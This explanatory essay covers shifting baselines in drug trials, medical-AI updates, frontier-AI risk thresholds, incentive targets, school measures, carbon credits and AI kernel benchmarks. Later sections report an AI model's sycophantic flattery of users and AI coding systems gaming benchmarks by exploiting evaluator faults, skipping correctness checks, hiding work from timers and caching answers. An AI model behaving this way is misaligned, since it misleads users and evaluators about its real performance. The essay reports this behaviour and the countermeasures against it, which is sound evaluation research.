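Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), looked for bio-creep in 175 applications for new drugs submitted between 2002 and 2009. According to GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 18 of the drugs based on non-inferiority trials, mostly with margins of 5 to 20%. GAO found no evidence of bio-creep. FDA officials explained that later trials would usually keep the original comparison drug unless a newer one had proved superior.

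That finding is reassuring about the FDA's procedures, but less so about the drugs themselves. As GAO points out, a trial without a placebo group can't measure how much better the new drug is than a placebo, so a loss of effectiveness over several generations of drugs could go unnoticed.

Trial results are more direct evidence. In *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) collected the results of 63 registered trials and found that the average effect slightly favoured the new treatments. In *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations for the Design and Interpretation*, Aberegg, Hersh and Samore (2017) examined 182 comparisons published in five leading medical journals. The new treatment did better in 95 and the old one in 87. Where the results could be expressed as a difference in risk, the average difference was close to zero.

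If new treatments are on average as good as old ones, treatment quality over a chain of trials follows something like a random walk rather than a steady decline. Rejecting the worst candidates makes quality tend to rise, though it can still fall in a particular chain. Aberegg and colleagues found few small trials in which the old treatment had done much better. This suggests that some such trials went unpublished, so the published record may make new treatments look better than they are.

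The margins offer limited protection. They averaged 8.7 percentage points in the trials that Aberegg and colleagues could compare, and 58% of all the trials gave no reason for the margin. In 22 comparisons the new treatment was significantly worse than the old one, but under the standard reporting guidelines only four of these counted as inferior, fifteen as inconclusive and three as non-inferior, because a treatment can be significantly worse and still be within the margin.

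In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) estimated how well the margins of 174 real trials would filter out worse treatments. They simulated each trial 10,000 times under three assumptions about the treatments that companies bring to trial.

| Share of new treatments that are worse, before the trial | Average share that are worse, among those that pass |
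|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 69% | 52% |
| 84% | 68% |

The trials always filter out some of the worse treatments, but under the two less favourable assumptions, most treatments that pass are worse than the ones they replace. The figures count any loss, however small, and nobody knows which assumption is right. The results that Beryl and Vach collected fit the first row best.

Patients who don't follow their assigned treatment make the filter weaker, because if some in each group take the other group's drug, the two groups' results become more alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that when 10% of patients switch, the chance of wrongly declaring a treatment non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

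### What makes a chain of trials fail

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of eleven trials. The first drug reduced the rate of a harmful event by a third compared with a placebo. Each of the ten later drugs had to keep at least half the estimated effect of the best approved drug. A chain failed if it approved a drug that reduced the rate by about 9% or less.

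Failures were rare when each drug worked equally well in every trial, occurring in at most 6% of chains and in about 1% or fewer under most settings. They became more common when the share of patients who could benefit from this type of drug fell from trial to trial, for example because patients who had found a drug that worked no longer volunteered. The comparison drug was then weaker than its record suggested, and up to 16.3% of chains failed. Larger trials helped less than one would expect, and up to 10.2% of chains still failed.

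The worst results came from adding a second moving baseline, with the quality of new drugs depending on the current standard. In one setting with a falling share of suitable patients, no chain failed when new drugs came from the same range of quality throughout, but 23% failed when new drugs were typically a little weaker than the current standard. These simulations compared each new drug with the approved drug that had the best estimated effect, so always comparing with the newest approved drug could give worse results.

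The first estimate also matters, because its error stays in every later estimate. Chains that eventually led to the approval of an ineffective drug had, on average, started with a larger overestimate of the first drug's effect.

Some fields have the conditions for bio-creep. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns that manufacturers of stents and artificial valves may test each generation only against the one before. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin partly on the original trials that compared the older drug with a placebo. This gives the chain of comparisons a fixed baseline without giving any new patient a placebo.

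### Updates to medical software

Manufacturers can change software far more often than they can change a drug, so a chain of updates can grow much faster. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting makers of medical AI update their products without a new review each time, as long as they followed a procedure agreed in advance. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) simulated several such procedures in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*.

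The software detects a disease. Its *sensitivity* is the share of sick patients it identifies, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than a margin of 0.05 and at least one improves. A manufacturer can therefore trade a little of one for more of the other.

In one simulation, each proposed update lost 0.025 (half the margin) on one measure and gained 0.0125 (a quarter of the margin) on the other, with the losing measure alternating from one update to the next. The table shows such a series from an invented starting value of 0.85.

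| Updates | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.825 | 0.8625 |
| 2 | 0.8375 | 0.8375 |
| 3 | 0.8125 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| 20 | 0.725 | 0.725 |

Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two updates worsen both measures by 0.0125, and twenty worsen them by 0.125. The second update would fail a comparison with the first version, because it is better on neither measure. In the simulation, comparing each update with the latest approved version consistently let the software deteriorate. A manufacturer could produce such a series unintentionally, for instance by repeatedly making the software simpler or cheaper.

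Comparing every update with a fixed baseline, the first version, has a different weakness. Feng and colleagues simulated proposals that improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. In this simulation, the fixed baseline performed worst because once the software was much better than the first version, almost any decline still passed.

Suppose the first version scored 80 on a single test, a later one reached 92, and the latest scores 88. If an update may score up to 5 points below the baseline, the choice of baseline determines how low the next update can score.

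| The update must be within 5 points of | Lowest acceptable score |
|---|---|
| The first version | 75 |
| The latest version | 83 |
| Every approved version | 87 |

Comparing a new version with every approved version amounts to comparing it with the best score so far on each measure. This baseline can only rise, so it allows improvement while limiting the total loss. Feng and colleagues based two rules on this baseline, and both controlled the decline in the first simulation.

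The rules also have to account for unacceptable updates that pass by luck. If a manufacturer submits twenty such updates and each has a 5% chance of passing its test, one will pass on average. The stricter of the two rules therefore limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each test takes up part of that allowance until it leaves the window. The other rule also increases the allowance whenever an update proves clearly superior.

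This protection slows good updates. Feng and colleagues measured utility, the average performance of the approved software over time. In the simulation with alternating improvement and decline, the rule that compares each proposal with the latest version gave the highest utility, because its tests were easier to pass. When every proposal improved both measures by 4%, approving everything worked best, and the latest-version rule ended about 4% ahead of the less strict of the two protective rules.

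The drawback was small when the software improved by learning from a growing set of patient records. A rule that cannot detect an improvement of 0.01 can still approve a later version that is 0.03 better, because small gains add up in such comparisons, as small losses do.

All these results come from simulations, most of them with an unchanging population of patients. When the ranking of the versions kept changing over time, even the protective rules performed poorly, because a bad update could look good when tested. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that their two protective rules can't limit errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates. They suggest that experts could review the software every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic rule.

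### The US rules on pre-approved changes

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve changes in advance, and the agency issued final guidance for AI software two years later. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* that lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will test them and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

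Under the guidance, manufacturers should compare the device after each change with the device before any of the changes, and consider the combined effect of all the changes. This addresses the case where each update looks acceptable but together they make the device worse. Similarly, a company that seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to another company's device must compare it with the version the FDA authorised, not one updated under a plan.

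Both safeguards use a fixed baseline, so they could allow an improved device to lose its improvements. Whether a plan prevents this depends on the performance it requires of each update.

### An update that users preferred

Developers of general-purpose chatbots also update their models repeatedly, usually without a regulator's approval. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses.

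OpenAI described its pre-release checks in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). The new version did well on the standard tests. It also did well on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage in A/B tests, in which a small group of users got the new version while others kept the existing one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were good. None of the pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

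The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but together they may have made the model sycophantic. Separate comparisons can miss such a combined effect, which is why the FDA asks about all planned changes together.

A different baseline would probably not have caught the problem, because users who liked flattery could also have preferred the new version to the first GPT-4o. OpenAI needed to measure sycophancy directly, and it said afterwards that it would add such a measure to its release checks. The episode involved a single bad update, so it isn't evidence of slow drift over many versions.

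### The danger a new model adds

When a model could pose the most serious dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, its developer has to decide whether to release it at all. The developer can set an *absolute* threshold, which limits how dangerous the model may be regardless of what other tools exist, or consider the model's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds to what people can already do with those tools.

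In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for assessing a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing technology already poses. If a model gives instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, the danger of those instructions should not be attributed to the model. They found that many studies of misuse had not compared models with existing technology in this way.

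But what people can already do includes what earlier models let them do. Suppose a certain kind of attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, and each new model from any developer adds 0.2 percentage points to that chance.

| Rule for releasing a model | Releases it allows | Yearly chance of an attack after those releases |
|---|---|---|
| Adds at most 0.25 points to today's risk | All | No limit |
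| Adds at most 0.25 points to the original 1% | 1 | 1.2% |
| Total risk is at most 2% | 5 | 2% |

The first rule allows bio-creep in reverse. Every release adds an acceptable amount of danger, which becomes part of the baseline for the next release. After twenty releases the chance of an attack is 5%, although no developer has broken the rule. The other two rules differ from each other only in their numbers, because a limit on the change from a fixed baseline is also a limit on the level.

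Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a model reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risks if it gave novices meaningful help compared with a fixed "baseline of tools available in 2021", before ChatGPT existed. A new model therefore could not look harmless just because chatbots released after 2021 already offered the same help. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, the criterion was instead whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model might not meet that criterion simply because another model already offered the same help.

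Measuring marginal risk is also difficult. In a typical study, some participants plan a task with the model and others with only the internet. The internet now includes older chatbots, so researchers have to decide whether the comparison group may use them. Small studies can miss an added risk the size of the one in the example. As in a non-inferiority trial, failing to find a difference doesn't show that the difference is small, unless the whole range of plausible values is within a margin chosen in advance.

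### When somebody else has already raised the risk

The best argument for using marginal risk is that an absolute threshold can hold a developer responsible for danger it doesn't add. Suppose one company has published a model that anyone can download, raising the chance of an attack to 3%. A second company has an equally capable model. An absolute limit of 2% would forbid its release, but the chance of an attack would stay at 3% because people could still use the first model. The second company's customers would lose a useful product, and the restriction could even do harm if they switched to a developer with weaker safeguards.

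OpenAI accepted a limited form of this argument in its 2025 framework. If another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also had to keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". This last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but the minimum level of protection it sets falls if the competitor becomes more careless.

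Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 had a similar clause for cases where "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The third version, from February 2026, went further by dropping Anthropic's commitment to stop unilaterally if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also published separate recommendations for the whole industry and promised regular reports on the risks of its models.

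This argument works only if the other model is a real substitute. A second model adds risk if it is cheaper, easier to use or better at the step where attackers usually fail. The argument is weaker still when the other model is not yet public. If two developers are about to release equally dangerous models, each can correctly say that holding back alone would change little. If both release for that reason, the risk rises.

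Which rule is better depends partly on who has to follow it. A single developer can't undo the release of someone else's downloadable model, so an absolute threshold that binds only that developer may achieve little. A government can apply a threshold to every developer before any of them releases a model, which stops the baseline from rising.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to this. Developers join voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the code's safety chapter must define in advance the levels of risk they will accept, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. But developers choose these levels themselves, so two signatories can have different limits.

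The code also lets a developer skip some requirements, such as evaluation by outside experts, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier "safe reference model". The new model must not score higher than the reference on tests of dangerous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error. Even negligible increases could add up over many releases if each new model became the reference for the next. The code limits this by requiring that a reference model either predate the code or have gone through the full risk assessment itself.

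## Do targets for improvement reward a low starting point?

A developer that releases an AI model has little influence over how dangerous other companies' models already are. People with an improvement target often have more control over their baseline, and a lower baseline makes the same final result look better.

Suppose a company announces that next year its sales team will earn one point for every unit it sells above this year's total. If the team sells 100 units in both years, it earns nothing. If it lets sales slip to 90 this year and then brings them back to 100, it earns 10 points. Lowering the starting point in this way is called *baseline depression*, and is like letting a room go cold before the morning temperature reading.

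Now suppose the bonus covers both years, and this year's baseline is last year's 100. If sales slip to 90 this year and recover to 100 next year, the team loses 10 points and then earns them back. At a discount factor of 0.9, those later points are worth only 9 today, so the team no longer gains from the slump. But it gains little from extra sales either. One more sale this year earns 1 point and raises next year's baseline by 1, which subtracts 0.9, for a net gain of 0.1. If the sale takes effort that the team values at 0.4 points, the team won't make it. Economists use the term *ratchet effect* when people hold back because today's result becomes tomorrow's baseline.

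| What the bonus rewards | Value today of one extra sale this year | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's change only | −0.9 | Sells less on purpose |
| Both years' changes | 0.1 | Makes only the easiest sales |
| Both years' sales above last year's 100 | 1 | Makes every sale that is worth the effort |

If only next year's change counts, discounting makes a slump less profitable but removes the incentive only for a team that doesn't care about next year at all. If both changes count, any discounting makes a slump unprofitable, because the loss comes first. Removing the ratchet effect takes much steeper discounting. At a discount factor of 0.5, an extra sale is worth 0.5 points, which is enough to justify the effort. A fixed baseline removes both the incentive to slump and the ratchet effect, as long as it dates from before the team knew about the bonus.

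Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the use of current performance in setting future targets an almost universal feature of economic planning, and analysed it over many periods. Usually only part of a good result enters the next target. If the target closes a fraction λ of the gap between itself and the latest result each year, one extra sale raises later targets by λ, λ(1 − λ), λ(1 − λ)² and so on. Subtracting the discounted sum of these from the point earned today gives

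value of an extra sale = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γλ)

At γ = 0.9, the fraction of the incentive that remains is 0.1 if the target follows results completely, 0.27 if λ is 0.3, and 0.53 if λ is 0.1. So even a target that moves slowly can remove almost half the incentive.

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment in which the ratchet effect was substantial when there was no competition in the labour market and nearly disappeared when there was. Evidence from real companies is harder to interpret. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) shows that the tests in earlier studies can detect a ratchet effect where none exists.

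### Why schools are judged on progress

Judging schools on the level their pupils reach would avoid these incentives, but that level depends heavily on which pupils a school admits. Suppose one school's pupils arrive with an average score of 70 and leave with 75, while another's arrive with 45 and leave with 65. The second school has probably taught its pupils more, even though its results are lower. CentreForum and Pearson's *Progress matters* argued on these grounds that progress is the fairest measure of a primary school and should be the government's main one.

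A pass rate also gives schools a reason to concentrate on pupils near the pass mark. With a pass mark of 60, raising one pupil from 58 to 61 improves the rate, but raising another from 20 to 50 does not. *Left Behind by Design* (Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach, 2010) studied fifth-grade pupils in Chicago after a local reform in 1996 and a national one in 2002, both of which judged schools by the number of pupils who reached a set standard. Pupils in the middle of the range scored noticeably higher in reading and mathematics than similar pupils had before each reform, but the weakest pupils did not.

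The pass mark causes this problem, not the use of a level. An average score is also a level objective, but it counts a point gained by a weak pupil as much as any other. A progress target with a threshold, such as the share of pupils who gain at least ten points, would have the same problem.

### Scores at age seven in England

English schools provide a natural experiment on whether schools lower a baseline when they are judged on improvement. Some children attend one all-through primary school until they are 11. Others attend an infant school until they are 7 and then a separate junior school. For years, the government judged schools partly on pupils' progress between assessments at 7 and 11. Low scores at 7 therefore made it easier for an all-through primary to show progress later, whereas for an infant school those scores were the final result.

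FFT Education Datalab's *We worry about teachers inflating results* (2015) compares the assessments of 7-year-olds in infant schools and all-through primaries. Until 2003, external markers graded the tests, and infant schools scored only slightly higher. After teachers took over the assessment, the gap widened sharply. Datalab attributes this to teachers in all-through primaries giving lower assessments, especially to the most able pupils.

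Better teaching in infant schools is an unlikely explanation, because pupils made about the same progress between 5 and 11 in both systems. The infant schools' apparent advantage also faded when they merged with junior schools into all-through primaries.

Later data make it less clear which schools were distorting the scores. FFT Education Datalab's *What can we learn from Key Stage 1 scaled scores* (2018) compared teachers' assessments with test results in a sample of 2,400 schools, according to Tes' *Infant school KS1 assessments more generous than primaries*. Infant schools tended to give higher assessments than all-through primaries for the same test score. But across the whole sample, teachers judged that 77% of pupils met the standard in reading, while only 68% met it on the test. The difference between the two types of school may come from all-through primaries marking pupils down,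 infant schools marking them up, or both.

One head teacher, quoted in Tes' *Are schools altering results*, doubted that primaries would lower their scores, because inspectors would then criticise them for poor progress before age 7. That pressure probably limits the distortion, but it doesn't explain why the gap opened when teachers took over the marking.

Junior schools are at a disadvantage because another school sets their baseline. The Tes article *Why are junior schools less likely to get a top rating?* found that inspectors had rated 13% of junior schools outstanding, compared with 18% of all-through primaries and 37% of infant schools. Other differences between the schools may contribute to the gap.

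Measuring from an earlier assessment, at about age 5, shrinks the difference in progress by more than half, according to FFT Education Datalab's *Why do pupils who went to infant and first schools appear to* (2018). But assessments at that age predict results at 11 less well, so they correct less accurately for differences in intake. FFT Education Datalab's *How could Key Stage 2 progress measures be calculated in 2024* (2023) adds that a junior school would then get credit or blame for what an infant school had done. England now has a baseline assessment in the first year of school (Tes, *Primary assessment*, 2026). A school has had little time to affect a child's score at that point, but it still has a reason to want the score to be low.

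### Two scores, two errors

Progress is also harder to measure than attainment, because the errors in both scores enter the difference. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between pupils. Suppose scores at 7 and at 11 each have a variance of 100, of which 10 is measurement error, so both have a reliability of 0.9. If the correlation between them is 0.8, the variance of the difference is

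100 + 100 − 2 × 80 = 40

The errors are independent, so they contribute 10 + 10 = 20 of this. Half of the variation in progress is therefore noise, and the reliability is only 0.5. Subtracting removes most of the real differences between pupils, because these are similar at both ages, but it removes none of the error.

Averaging over many pupils reduces the noise. In a year group of 25, these errors would typically move the average gain by about 0.9 points. But a school whose pupils had an unlucky day at age 7 will tend to show good progress later, even if nobody manipulated the results. A low baseline followed by a large gain is therefore weak evidence of cheating in any one school. The English comparison is stronger evidence because bad luck should affect both kinds of school equally.

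A government-funded study of eight schools in west Cumbria, reported by Tes, found the results at age 7 too inaccurate to serve as a baseline. It also suggested that infant schools might be taking advantage of imprecise rules to raise their scores.

### Credits for destroying waste gas

A carbon credit rewards a project for reducing greenhouse gas emissions below a baseline, the amount it would otherwise have emitted. Because improvement means lower emissions, the incentive is to overstate the baseline.

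Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, factories could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a refrigerant. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* puts the cost of destruction at less than €1 for the equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide, while credits sold for more than €24 at their peak in 2008. At such prices, a factory could profit by making extra HFC-23 just to destroy it.

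*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6, both waste gases. According to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, the amount of waste gas the plants generated rose dramatically between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that three large projects removed safeguards from their documentation in 2011 and then raised gas production to unprecedented levels.

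Growing demand for the plants' ordinary products probably doesn't explain the increase at two or more of the plants, where output of the main product had not risen to match, according to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015). Schneider's earlier *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011), on projects in developing countries, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it.

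The total effect on emissions is less certain. In the scheme for developing countries, some factories raised production between 2001 and 2004, the years used to set their baselines, and later received too many credits. Carbon Pulse describes a study that found other projects received too few, so the errors may have roughly cancelled out. Even so, the factories that raised production profited from their higher baselines.

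Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) concluded in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* that about three-quarters of the credits from the scheme that covered Russia probably did not represent additional reductions. They estimated that using those credits may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes. This figure includes credits for projects that would have gone ahead anyway, so manipulated baselines account for only part of it.

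Forest credits have a similar weakness, because their baseline is a forecast of how many trees would be cut down without the project. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Thales West and colleagues compared deforestation in 26 forest projects across six countries with deforestation in similar unprotected areas. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the others had reduced it by much less than they claimed. The study shows that the baselines were too high, but not whether anyone set them too high on purpose.

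### Speed-ups over slow code

Many tests of AI programming systems measure *speed-up*, the running time of reference code divided by the running time of the system's code. If the reference code takes twice as long, the same program gets twice the score. A system that cannot slow down the reference code can still benefit if the test's designers chose slow code.

KernelBench, a widely used test of AI systems, compares the speed of the *kernels* they write (small programs that run on graphics chips) with that of reference code in the software library PyTorch. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average speed-up of 3.13 for its system on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49 when tasks with various defects were excluded. Of the 88 tasks the paper lists as defective, 74 had inefficient reference code.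 In one of these, the system's kernel was 51 times as fast as a reference that multiplied matrices in a needlessly slow way. The kernel's speed-up was legitimate, but most of it came from the slowness of the reference.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of a weak baseline from that of cheating. PyTorch has a faster mode for multiplying matrices, which can be turned on with one setting and little loss of accuracy, but the original test left it off. Zhang and colleagues turned it on and also checked each kernel on new kinds of input. Together these changes reduced GPT-5.5's average speed-up from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were on average slower than ordinary PyTorch.

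On chains of operations, the faster baseline alone reduced the speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new inputs lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85. The new inputs made more difference on single operations, where they lowered the speed-up from 1.37 to 1.17 before the faster baseline brought it to 0.90. One kernel had appeared 374 times as fast as the reference because it skipped a calculation that the original test inputs did not need.

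Several other well-known failures came from faulty measurement, not from the baseline. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, then apologised after outsiders found errors. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said its system had exploited a fault in the evaluation code and sometimes avoided the check for correct answers. In an early version of *CUDA-L1* (2025), 82 of 250 programs appeared faster than they were because they did some of their work where the timer could not detect it. The average speed-up was 18 times.

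Cheating of this kind is common enough to distort results. Shetty and Jain (2025) used an AI judge to inspect models' solutions to GSO, a test based on improvements that expert programmers had made to real software. The judge classified 30% of the average model's solutions as attempts to game the test, and 18% of all solutions were exploits that passed the correctness tests.

### How later tests changed the target

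A faster reference reduces the problem, but a designer can also measure how close a program comes to a fixed target. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) counts an attempt as a success if it achieves at least 95% of the expert's performance. This filters out many crude exploits as well as trivial gains over slow code, but the threshold treats a program that reaches 94% as no better than one that achieves nothing. *PerfCodeBench* (2026) instead scores a program by how much of the gap between the original code and an expert's version it closes, although it gives no extra credit for beating the expert.

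Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, use a limit set by the hardware. From the amount of arithmetic and data a task requires, they calculate the shortest time T_min in which a given chip could finish it. If T_b is the running time of the baseline and T that of the new program, the score is

(T_b − T_min)/((T − T_min) + (T_b − T_min))

A program that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1. For a program that takes 75 milliseconds, with a hardware limit of 50 milliseconds, the table shows how the score changes as the baseline gets slower.

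| Baseline (ms) | Speed-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 200 | 2.67 | 0.86 |
| 400 | 5.33 | 0.93 |

A weak baseline still raises the score, but can't raise it above 1. Across their tasks, Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a program's speed-up and its distance from the limit, so a speed-up by itself reveals little about how close a program is to the limit. A program could be ten times as fast as the reference and still take more than ten times the shortest possible time.

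A better target doesn't prevent cheating. Lin and colleagues rejected 14.5% of submissions for cheating, most often for using less precise arithmetic than the task required. But a hardware limit can expose some cheats, because a program that appears to beat the limit has probably skipped some of the work. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* recommends this check for the original test. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) instead runs each kernel inside the full software that would use it and times the whole system.

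*HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) grades programs on secret inputs that change each time. When the researchers deliberately relaxed this rule, one program appeared to run 5,309 times as fast as the reference because it had stored an earlier answer. On new inputs, it ran 20 times as fast as the reference.

Small speed-ups have the same reliability problem as pupils' progress, since the running times before and after a change both vary from one measurement to the next. Budanaz and colleagues cite a study that re-timed programs from four tests, 30 times each, and found that only 6.11% of those labelled as fast were significantly faster than the reference. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) re-ran the human-written improvements behind three tests on several machines. In one of these tests, SWE-Perf, only 11 of the 140 tasks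 still met the test's own criteria on every machine, mainly because the improvements were so small. *GPUPhysBench* (2026) therefore counts a program as faster only if it beats the reference by more than 5%, and HPCAgent-Bench gives credit only for differences that pass a statistical test.

A designer can also test how much a weak baseline matters. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) scored 16 AI systems by the share of running time they saved on 32 scientific programs. They then replaced the original programs with versions that had the same code but ran under better settings. Every system's score fell, but only by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points. The leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, went from 67.4% to 66.3%. Easy gains that the original programmers missed therefore explain little of the systems' success in this test.
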